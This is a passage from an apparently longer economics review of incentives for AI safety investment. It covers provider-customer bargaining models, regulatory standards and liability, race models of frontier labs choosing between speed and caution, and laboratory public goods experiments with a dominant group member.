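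Although the provider's safety level is 4 against an optimum of 16, every customer's chatbot still reaches a total of 10. The loss is financial, because eight customers each pay for work that the provider could have done once. The table shows how this changes with bargaining power.

| Provider's bargaining power | Provider's level | Worth to each customer | Each customer adds | Total spending on safety data |
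|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 67 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 63 |

Only subscriptions close the gap completely. A token fee weakens a customer against its competitors, so each dollar it pays the provider reduces its profit by more than a dollar. With eight customers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the loss is about $1.21. The provider then chooses a level of 2.7 instead of 4, and even with full bargaining power it chooses only 10.9.

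### What the example implies about dominance

A provider with bargaining power near 1 invests the efficient amount, because it collects nearly all the savings. But it also keeps almost the whole gain from every deal, so its customers end up barely better off than if they had never used AI. The table is therefore not a clear argument for a dominant provider.

Eliminating rivals would not make the provider's model safer either, though the provider could then charge more. Tsoy considers competing providers, possible entrants and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each gives customers a better alternative to the provider's deal, which lowers its fees but leaves its safety investment unchanged.

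That conclusion assumes that one provider serves all eight customers. If a second provider took four of them, the formula would give each provider a level of (4 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 1, which means no additional training. The customers would make up the difference, and total spending would rise from 67 to 72.

Once the provider has enough customers, its size also raises total safety. If accidents and data cost each customer the same as before, a provider with 40 customers would choose a level of 100, worth the full 10 units to each, and the customers would add nothing. With 80 customers, total safety would reach 12.6. The effect is strongest if the new customers are in separate markets. When they all compete in one market, each earns less profit as their number grows, and Tsoy finds that total safety can fall at first.

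Safety training gives an incumbent the same cost advantage as the rest of a model's training. In the example, safety training costs 3, and an entrant would have to recover all of it from its first customer. The incumbent can charge each of its eight customers half that amount, 1.5, and collect 12.

### Competition among the customers

A customer that reduces its accident costs can take business from its competitors, so it gains more than the industry does. With eight customers and the same substitutability of 0.5, it gains 3.3 times as much as the industry. Each customer in the example chooses a total of 10, but their combined profit would be highest at about 5.5. Tsoy also calculates a "market welfare" optimum, which includes consumers' gains from cheaper products but not the harm accidents do to them. That optimum is 9.9, very close to the customers' choice of 10.

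Competition also cuts profits, which leaves a firm with less to lose from an accident, so Tsoy finds that more competition can lower safety investment. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses a similar model of one provider and competing customers, and separates price competition from quality competition. In it, fiercer price competition leads customers to use less data when they adapt the provider's model. That data improves overall quality rather than safety specifically, but a business cutting prices to survive seems likely to spend less on safety too.

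### Standards, audits and subsidies

Tsoy assumes regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to the eight-customer example, with bargaining power of 0.5. Spending includes any part a government pays.

| Policy | Provider's level | Each customer adds | Final safety | Total spending on safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 10 | 67 |
| Finished products must reach 8 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 67 |
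| Finished products must reach 12 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 83 |
| Audit requires a provider level of 9 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 64 |
| Subsidy covers half the provider's data costs | 16 | 6 | 10 | 63 |
| Subsidy covers half the customers' data costs | 1 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 105 |
| Fines double the cost of accidents | 4 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 100 |

A minimum standard of 8 changes nothing, because customers already reach 10. A standard of 12 raises safety, but each customer has to spend 2 more on data to reduce its accident losses by about 1.7. Tsoy warns that customers may stop using AI if the standard is too strict.

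The audit lowers the cost of safety but does not raise the final level. The provider loses 1, and its customers together gain 4. To raise final safety, the audit would have to require a provider level above 100, and the provider might then leave the market.

Subsidizing the provider brings its investment to the industry optimum, again without changing final safety. The subsidy costs the government 7.5, while the customers gain 8 and the provider 3.5, so a tax on them could pay for it, as Tsoy suggests. Subsidizing the customers instead leads them to build safer products, but the provider stops investing because its training now saves them less money.

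To make products safer in this situation, a regulator has to change how much safety customers aim for, through fines, a strict standard or cheaper data. Measures aimed at the provider mostly reduce waste. They raise safety only when the provider already does so much safety work that customers add none.

### How a weak standard can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) find in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* that a minimum standard that applies only to the companies adapting a model can make the final product less safe than having no standard. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a rule that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

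An earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), sets out a simple case. Before either invests, a developer and a specialist company agree on how to divide revenue. The developer brings the product's safety to x, at a cost of x². The specialist then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)², and the product earns revenue of y. If they share revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

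Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The developer can do nothing and still count on a product with safety of 0.49, so its profit rises to 0.245. The specialist has to do all the work and makes only 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the standard.

A badly chosen standard can reduce safety further when the developer receives a larger share of revenue. Safety can fall to about 0.30 if the developer's share is 80 percent, but no lower than 0.45 if it is 20 percent. In Tsoy's model, a provider that keeps more of the gain invests more, so the two models have opposite implications for whether a provider's strength is good for safety.

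Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of bargaining and competition, but the timing of the bargain is enough to explain it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a fixed share of revenue, and revenue depends on final safety. Once a standard guarantees that level of safety, further work by the developer only saves the specialist money, and the developer gets none of the savings. In Tsoy's model, the provider and customer bargain after the provider has done its work, so the provider's fee rises with the amount it saves the customer.

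If Laufer and colleagues' firms bargained at that later point, over revenue minus the specialist's costs, a weak standard could not backfire, even with quadratic costs. The standard would require nothing extra of the specialist if the developer kept to its original level of effort. If the developer did less, the standard could only force the specialist to spend more than it wanted to. That would leave less to share, so the developer would have no reason to cut back. The danger is therefore greatest under long-term contracts that fix the division of revenue in advance. A provider that renegotiates its fees with each new AI model is closer to the provider Tsoy describes.

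Laufer and colleagues also find that rules can help both firms. If the developer has to raise safety to 0.5 and the specialist to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both firms would like to make this deal without a regulator, but once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better by cutting back. The researchers suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. That motive is more innocent than raising rivals' costs, since the rule benefits the developer without hurting a competitor.

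They then simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Both firms gained when the requirements on them were roughly equal. Safety fell when the requirements were weak and applied mostly to the specialist. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both model providers and companies that build applications, so it at least avoids regulating only the specialist. Laufer cautions, however, that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

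### Who pays when something goes wrong

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual view from the economics of accident law. When several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that isn't legally liable for it will tend to do too little to prevent it. Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability between the provider and its customers changes only the fees, because the provider raises them to cover its share.

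Tsoy's result assumes that a provider and a customer can bargain over the customer's safety work as well as the fee. If they can't, or if their contract fixes the provider's reward in advance, the traditional worry still applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a contract between two companies also does nothing for the person harmed. In Tsoy's model, adding new liability, rather than dividing existing liability differently, raises safety when training can prevent most accidents. When training can't, new liability mainly lowers profits and may also reduce investment.

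### Where the model stops applying

Tsoy deals with everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Tsoy assumes that the number of accidents grows in proportion to use and that the accident rate falls steadily with more data. A single disaster fits neither assumption, and many of its victims might never have dealt with the provider or its customers.

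Even with everyday errors, companies respond only to the costs that reach them through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy shows that counting consumers' injuries too does not necessarily raise the best level of safety. Safer chatbots are cheaper for businesses, which then sell more, and because some accidents will happen however good the training is, more sales can mean more injuries.

The main results also assume that customers are identical and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. Tsoy can solve the case of unequal customers only when all of them add data or none do. If they all add data and pay by subscription, the provider's investment depends on the number of customers but not their size, because its training saves each customer the same amount of data.

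Tsoy extends the model to several providers, but the extension still leaves out races between developers, and each provider's safety work still covers only its own customers. A lab that publishes a test suite or a security fix earns no fees from its rivals' customers, so the incentive in Tsoy's model does not explain why a lab would give either away.

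## Models of a race: what one developer's restraint achieves

Unlike Tsoy's provider, a frontier developer is usually racing others to build the next generation of AI, and the most useful thing it can do for safety may be to slow down. This restraint is a public good because everyone, including the lab's rivals, shares the lower risk, while the lab that slows down may lose its place in the market. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

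Formal models of the problem go back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, the project succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in disaster.

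When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety, but this would increase its risk of disaster, so it would do so only if it badly wanted to avoid losing. A leader that is ahead by Δ can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the teams mind being beaten by one another. A leader with no lead takes no precautions. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

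In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, however cautious it is. A real lab that slows down may well be overtaken.

### Three identical labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models what happens when one lab takes that risk. It follows several labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

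The danger comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research gradually builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer at each level. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the extra time adds to it, so delay makes the labs safer.

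In this model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. If three labs finish together, each has a one in three chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance.

Several inputs to Gan's model come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The example has three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. These figures are judgments rather than measurements. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest for the prize so that they would choose to do so. Gan therefore assumes that the labs race hard, and uses the model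 to examine what would slow them.

### What a month of delay costs

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly hazard over the takeoff period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39). The "value of a month", V, is how much one more month of delay lowers this total, so a V of 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01.

If a common rule makes all three labs wait a month, none gains ground on the others. The only cost is a month's delay in profits, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent, so the labs are better off waiting as long as V is at least 0.25 percent.

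A lab that waits alone pays the same 0.25 percent and also reduces its chance of the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent. In return it gets only a third of V, because it accounts for only a third of the industry's danger. It will accept the month only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V at least 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. The general condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent). The contest sensitivity κ, 0.075 here, measures how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds, and π, here 0.5, is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end. With three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest adds 7.5 percent.

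Free-riding and the contest reinforce each other, and the labs race at 50 percent only when both are present. When one lab waits, it also makes the other two safer, but it ignores that benefit. If each lab counted the benefit but still had to compete for the prize, its hurdle would be 2.75 percent, and the labs would put 3.1 percent of their compute into research. If the prize did not depend on speed but each lab still ignored the benefit to the others, the hurdle would be 0.75 percent and the research share 0.33 percent.

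Under the common rule that is best for the labs, each puts 0.06 percent of its compute into capability research. The takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. At first, the rule nearly stops capability research. But Gan assumes that each lab's compute keeps doubling every six months, so by the end 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire compute at the start. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

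### One lab nearly stops

Gan then has one lab adopt the 0.06 percent share while its two rivals respond in their own interest. The rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the lab instead cuts its research share only to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

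The next table adds what each lab can expect to earn, in multiples of B, according to Gan's payoff formula.

| Case | Research share | Probability of catastrophe | Value to the restrained lab | Value to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One nearly stops | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. It loses roughly a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's value doubles. All three would do much better under the common rule, so they have a commercial reason to want one. But a voluntary pledge to follow it would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

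Most of the fall in risk comes from the lower hazard of the restrained lab's own work. The industry's total hazard is the average of the three labs' figures, which are 0.06 for the restrained lab and 1.39 for a lab at full speed. If the rivals had not slowed, the average would have been 0.95 and the probability of catastrophe 61 percent. Their slowing lowers that probability by only another 4 percentage points. Each rival slows because it now has almost an even chance of the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it slows only slightly because the two are still racing each other. With a smaller prize, they could even respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

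### How much depends on the inputs

The 27 percent figure is for one of three identical labs, so it doesn't apply to a dominant developer. If one lab accounted for 60 percent of the danger and nearly stopped while its rivals carried on as before, the same arithmetic would put the probability of catastrophe at about 45 percent. That reduction is 44 percent of the one the common rule achieves. But the rivals might not carry on as before if the leader's customers and engineers moved to them.

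The results also depend on the level of risk. Gan repeats the main calculations with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 points, to 3.8 percent, instead of by 69 points. If the full-speed probability were below about 11.8 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into research even if speed did not improve their chance of winning the prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. If one accepts the surveys' figures, impatience and free-riding are enough to explain the race without a contest for the prize.

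The race speeds up as more labs join. The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. With a single lab the formula gives 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

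In the model, four labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and leave none for customers. They can do this because revenue during the takeoff does not count there. A real lab needs its customers' money to buy chips, so the model probably exaggerates how far labs can go in either direction.

### Audits and open publication

Gan also estimates the effect of voluntary safety audits like those six AI and chip companies agreed to in September 2026, in a White House accord that set no limit on speed. If the audits lead every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, but the labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. If the audits instead make safety research more productive, faster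 racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

When all three labs spend five times as much on safety, they achieve only slightly more than when one lab nearly stops. The labs use part of the extra safety to move faster, much as Tsoy's customers cut their own safety work when the provider did more. Gan does not model the audits themselves, which could find problems that no amount of compute would have fixed.

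In another result, all the labs slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. This runs against the usual worry that openness speeds up a race. When findings are shared, extra research by one lab advances every lab equally, so that lab can't get ahead. The danger the research creates and the time it saves also affect all the labs equally, so each lab weighs the two as the whole industry would.

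In practice, labs publish more slowly and keep some of their work private. Even a short delay gives the publisher a head start, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. The result also requires every lab to take part, because a lab that published alone would help competitors who gave it nothing back.

### When one firm is ahead

Gan's labs choose a research share at the start and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and one may be ahead of the other. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and that risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past the threshold.

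Only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good, because the less restrained firm determines the risk for both. A leader can remove the danger by staying at the threshold, but only until the follower overtakes it.

In a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, because a more capable product earns more, and then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as the threshold does. If safety is too far behind when the game begins, the leader never stops, because by waiting it would give up too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long.

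Whether pacing can last depends on the risk. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The risk is summarized by an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, possibly rising, hazard. There are three cases:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race. This is the extra profit growth both get from racing together instead of pacing together, and the risk is too small to outweigh it.
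- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1−g)α, universal racing can't last. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader at the threshold gains by staying there for a while.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts at the threshold, slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival then does the same, both are safe permanently. If the rival never slows down, the leader gets a brief spell of safety and loses its lead. That outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make the leader race. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, slowing down is better for the leader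 than racing only if it changes what the rival does next.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. With a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms in this example can only race. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs halve, to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes possible. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, but if a leader can raise it by publishing tests and security fixes, doing so also makes its own restraint more likely to succeed. Racing remains possible, so better tools do not guarantee that anyone will slow down.

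### What rivals can see

A lab can work on a model for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model is hidden and neither earns money nor creates danger. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can use the lag to build a lead before its rival responds.

The lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk, where pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. At lower risk pacing fails regardless of the lag, and at higher risk it lasts regardless. With α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a lab, such as the research organization METR, could shorten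 the lag by tracking models before release.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, in which a firm that stops can never start again, also considers trust. They find that if each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops, both race until disaster strikes. With more trust, stopping at once becomes possible. Faster detection can at first prevent this, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it sees that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once becomes possible again.

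Armstrong and colleagues found instead that more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, the greatest possible dislike of losing, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 percent probability of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if every team knows all the capabilities. With five teams, the probabilities are 80 and 83 percent.

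The two results differ because firms can respond to the information in different ways. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so a leader that discovers a close rival can respond only by choosing a lower one. Firms that meet repeatedly can use the same information to punish a rival that breaks a promise. A lab that opens its research to inspection therefore does the most good if it has also said how it will respond to its rivals' actions.

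### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Labs may cut safety to move faster, a choice Gan rules out by fixing the safety share. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does arrive.

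An earlier version of Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026), *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, helps explain why. A firm's recklessness matters only if the firm wins, because the danger depends on how the winner divided its resources. The more rivals a firm has, the less likely it is to win, so the less it worries about the consequences of its haste.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to AGI even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the outcome safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes the outcome more dangerous if the number is above it. A limit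 on compute could therefore make the outcome more dangerous in a market with only a few labs.

The university's account is more hopeful than Gan's about restraint by one firm. In the university's account, if a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab nearly stops, but the restrained lab ends up worse off. The two models treat the reward for speed and the source of danger differently, so nobody should rely on a favorable response from rivals without evidence about how real labs behave.

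*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects AI safety. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Safety may become harder to achieve as performance improves, and θ measures how much harder. If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, doubling a developer's compute for both lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 29 percent when θ is 2, but raises them by 19 percent when θ is 0.5. Under this assumption, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than 1.

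Giving one developer cheap compute can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favored one can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can raise the risk. It may intensify the race without deciding the winner, and the unsubsidized developer may cut corners to keep up. Cloud companies already offer favorable prices to partners, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI.

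Subsidizing the more careful developer is reliably better than subsidizing its rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only modestly, the subsidy can backfire. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The near-zero risk also depends on the prize being fixed. If a more capable model is worth more even without competition, a developer with no rivals still has a reason to put performance first.

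### Is concentration safer?

Most of these models support having fewer developers. In Gan's formula, a single lab moves at the pace of the common rule. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

Competition can sometimes make a race safer or slower. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can delay the release of AI as well as hurry it, because a firm may free-ride by waiting to learn from a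 rival's experience.

The models also support concentration less than they appear to, because they leave out much of what people dislike about monopoly. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it can't be used to compare the gain in safety with what customers would lose. A monopolist also doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. In every case they consider, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita find that firms move faster than is best for society.

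A merger is different from a lead. A developer with a lead gives up less of its chance of winning when it holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this effect in a model of a leading country and a trailing one. Suppose that racing against a rival that has paused triples the racer's odds of winning. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning still has a 75 percent chance if it pauses alone, while one of two equal competitors drops from 50 to 25 percent.

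The effect of a leader's pause depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, so a pause removes only the leader's share. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable model is dangerous, so a leader that stops at the safety threshold removes all of the danger until a rival passes that threshold. The OECD finds that developers typically stay in the top group for a few months, so this benefit would probably not last long unless rivals also paused.

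## Laboratory experiments on groups with one strong member

In Olson's theory of privileged groups, a member who gains from paying for everyone will pay, and the models of a race differ on how rivals respond when one developer holds back. Laboratory experiments can test such assumptions on real people. The experimenter sets every payoff, assigns the roles at random and changes one thing at a time, so the cause of any difference in behavior is fairly clear.

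Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each member of a group receives tokens and chooses how many to keep and how many to put into a shared account. Every token in the account pays every member a fixed return, whoever put it there. Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, had groups of three play for ten rounds, with 20 tokens per member each round and a return of 0.5. Giving a token cost the giver half a token but returned 1.5 tokens to the group as a whole. Each member finished a round with 20 tokens if nobody gave and 30 if everyone gave everything. A member who gave nothing while the other two gave everything finished with 40.

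Reuben and Riedl created a privileged group by raising one member's return to 1.5 tokens for each token given. That member maximizes their own earnings by giving all 20 tokens, whatever the others do. The other two still lose half a token on each one they give.

### What the strong member changed

In some sessions, members could also punish one another after seeing how much each had given. Each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three. The table shows averages per round for the 27 groups.

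| Tokens per round | Ordinary | Privileged | Ordinary, with punishment | Privileged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given by the group, out of 60 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Given by the strong member | – | 17.0 | – | 18.4 |
| Given by each other member | 4.2 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
| Earned by the strong member | – | 42.0 | – | 52.4 |
| Earned by each other member | 22.1 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 |

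Without punishment, privileged groups gave about twice as much as ordinary ones, and nearly all the difference came from the strong member. The weak members gave about the same in both kinds of group, neither following the strong member's example nor cutting back because of it. This is not evidence against the displacement that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian described, because here a token is worth the same however many are already in the account.

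The strong members held back 3 of their 20 tokens on average, although they lost money on every token they kept. They gave less after rounds in which the others had given little, and more in the last round, when holding back could no longer influence anyone. Reuben and Riedl interpret this as a way of disciplining the free-riders. Even a privileged group can therefore supply less than its strongest member's self-interest would justify.

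Punishment raised giving by 35 tokens in ordinary groups but only 11 in privileged ones. With punishment, privileged groups gave less than ordinary groups, though with six groups of each kind that difference could be chance (p = 0.12). The strong members punished with little regard to how much each of the others had given. Members who gave nothing and were punished for it raised their contributions only about half as much as in ordinary groups.

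Reuben and Riedl suspect that the strong and weak members disagreed about what was fair, and the weak members have a good argument. If the strong member pays alone, all three earn 30. If everyone gives everything, the strong member earns 90 and the other two still earn 30 each. In an ordinary group, by contrast, full cooperation raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30. A dominant lab that presses smaller ones to share the cost of a tool may meet similar resistance if it gets most of the extra benefit.

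Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, asked people what each member should give when returns differ, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. The groups cooperated even when their members disagreed about what was fair. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns are linear, as in Reuben and Riedl's game, but lowers it when the good yields returns only above a threshold. An incident database that is useless until most labs report to it would be a threshold good.

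### Leading by example

Everyone in Reuben and Riedl's game chose at the same time, but a strong member who visibly gives first might persuade the others to follow. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice*, compared two settings in which one member had a stronger incentive to give than the rest. The others cooperated more when giving was a sacrifice for the strong member than when it was the most profitable choice. If companies react the same way, an AI company that plainly profits from publishing a test suite sets a weaker example than one that gives up something to do so.

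Most experiments on leading by example use a leader who is no stronger than anyone else. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data from 14 of these experiments, mostly with groups of three or four, in which the experimenter picked the leader at random. Members gave 38 percent of their tokens on average when all chose at once and 51 percent when one member chose first. After controlling for differences between the studies, the gain was 11 percentage points. Leaders gave 60 percent and followers 48 percent, so leaders earned less than followers.

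Followers gave about 7 more tokens for every 10 more that the leader gave. In the most common design, with four members and a return of 0.4, each token the leader gives costs the leader 0.6. If the three followers each respond with 0.7 of a token, the leader gets back 0.84 and gains overall, though less than the followers do. The leader breaks even if each follower adds half a token. But leaders chose their own contributions, and some of the generous ones may have been in generous groups, so the true response is probably smaller than 0.7.

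Moving first can also reduce supply. In Varian's theory, a leader commits to giving little and leaves the rest to others. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) tested this with pairs of players in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*. In one version of the game, total supply was lower when one player went first, as the theory predicts, but the first movers gained less from it than predicted.

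### Leaders with power over the others

In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) gave some leaders the power to exclude members. Groups of four played 16 rounds with 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Contributions rose when one member led by example, and rose further when the leader could also exclude. It made no significant difference whether the same person always led or the members took turns. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data do show higher contributions under a fixed leader, but that comparison is partly between different studies.

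Exclusion turns the shared account into a club good. Gürerk and co-authors studied rewards and punishments instead, and found that both raised contributions more than leading by example did. Once a leader could reward or punish, leading by example did not raise contributions any further.

So leaders with power over the others get groups to contribute more than leaders who only set a good example. Yet when Güth and colleagues let groups appoint their own leader, only a minority managed to do so, even though groups with leaders did much better. A dominant lab can already cut off its customers, so its power is easier to establish than a leader's in the experiment, but the others may find it harder to accept.

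### When one volunteer is enough

With a best-shot good, the difficulty is deciding who acts, a problem the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a fix costs 2, a large lab values it at 10 and a small lab at 4, and either can supply it for both. The obvious outcome is that the large lab supplies it. But if neither lab knows what the other will do, there is another equilibrium in which each acts only some of the time. The large lab acts with a probability of 0.5, which makes the small lab indifferent between acting (4 − 2) and waiting (4 × 0.5). The small lab acts with a probability of 0.8, which makes the large lab indifferent between acting (10 − 2) and waiting (10 × 0.8).

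In this equilibrium, the lab with more to gain is less likely to act, and one time in ten neither lab acts. If the fix becomes worth 20 to the large lab, the small lab's probability of acting rises to 0.9 and the large lab's stays the same. Real labs could avoid this by announcing who is working on what. Without such a signal, a large stake doesn't guarantee that the large lab will volunteer. Harrison and Hirshleifer's finding that free-riding is worst with best-shot goods suggests that the problem is not only theoretical.

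### Whose project gets funded

In the games described so far, players could fund only one public good. An industry may also have to choose between, for example, the leader's test standard and one that the smaller firms prefer. Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) studied this kind of choice in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams*, with 360 participants, mostly students, who played 12 rounds in groups of four.

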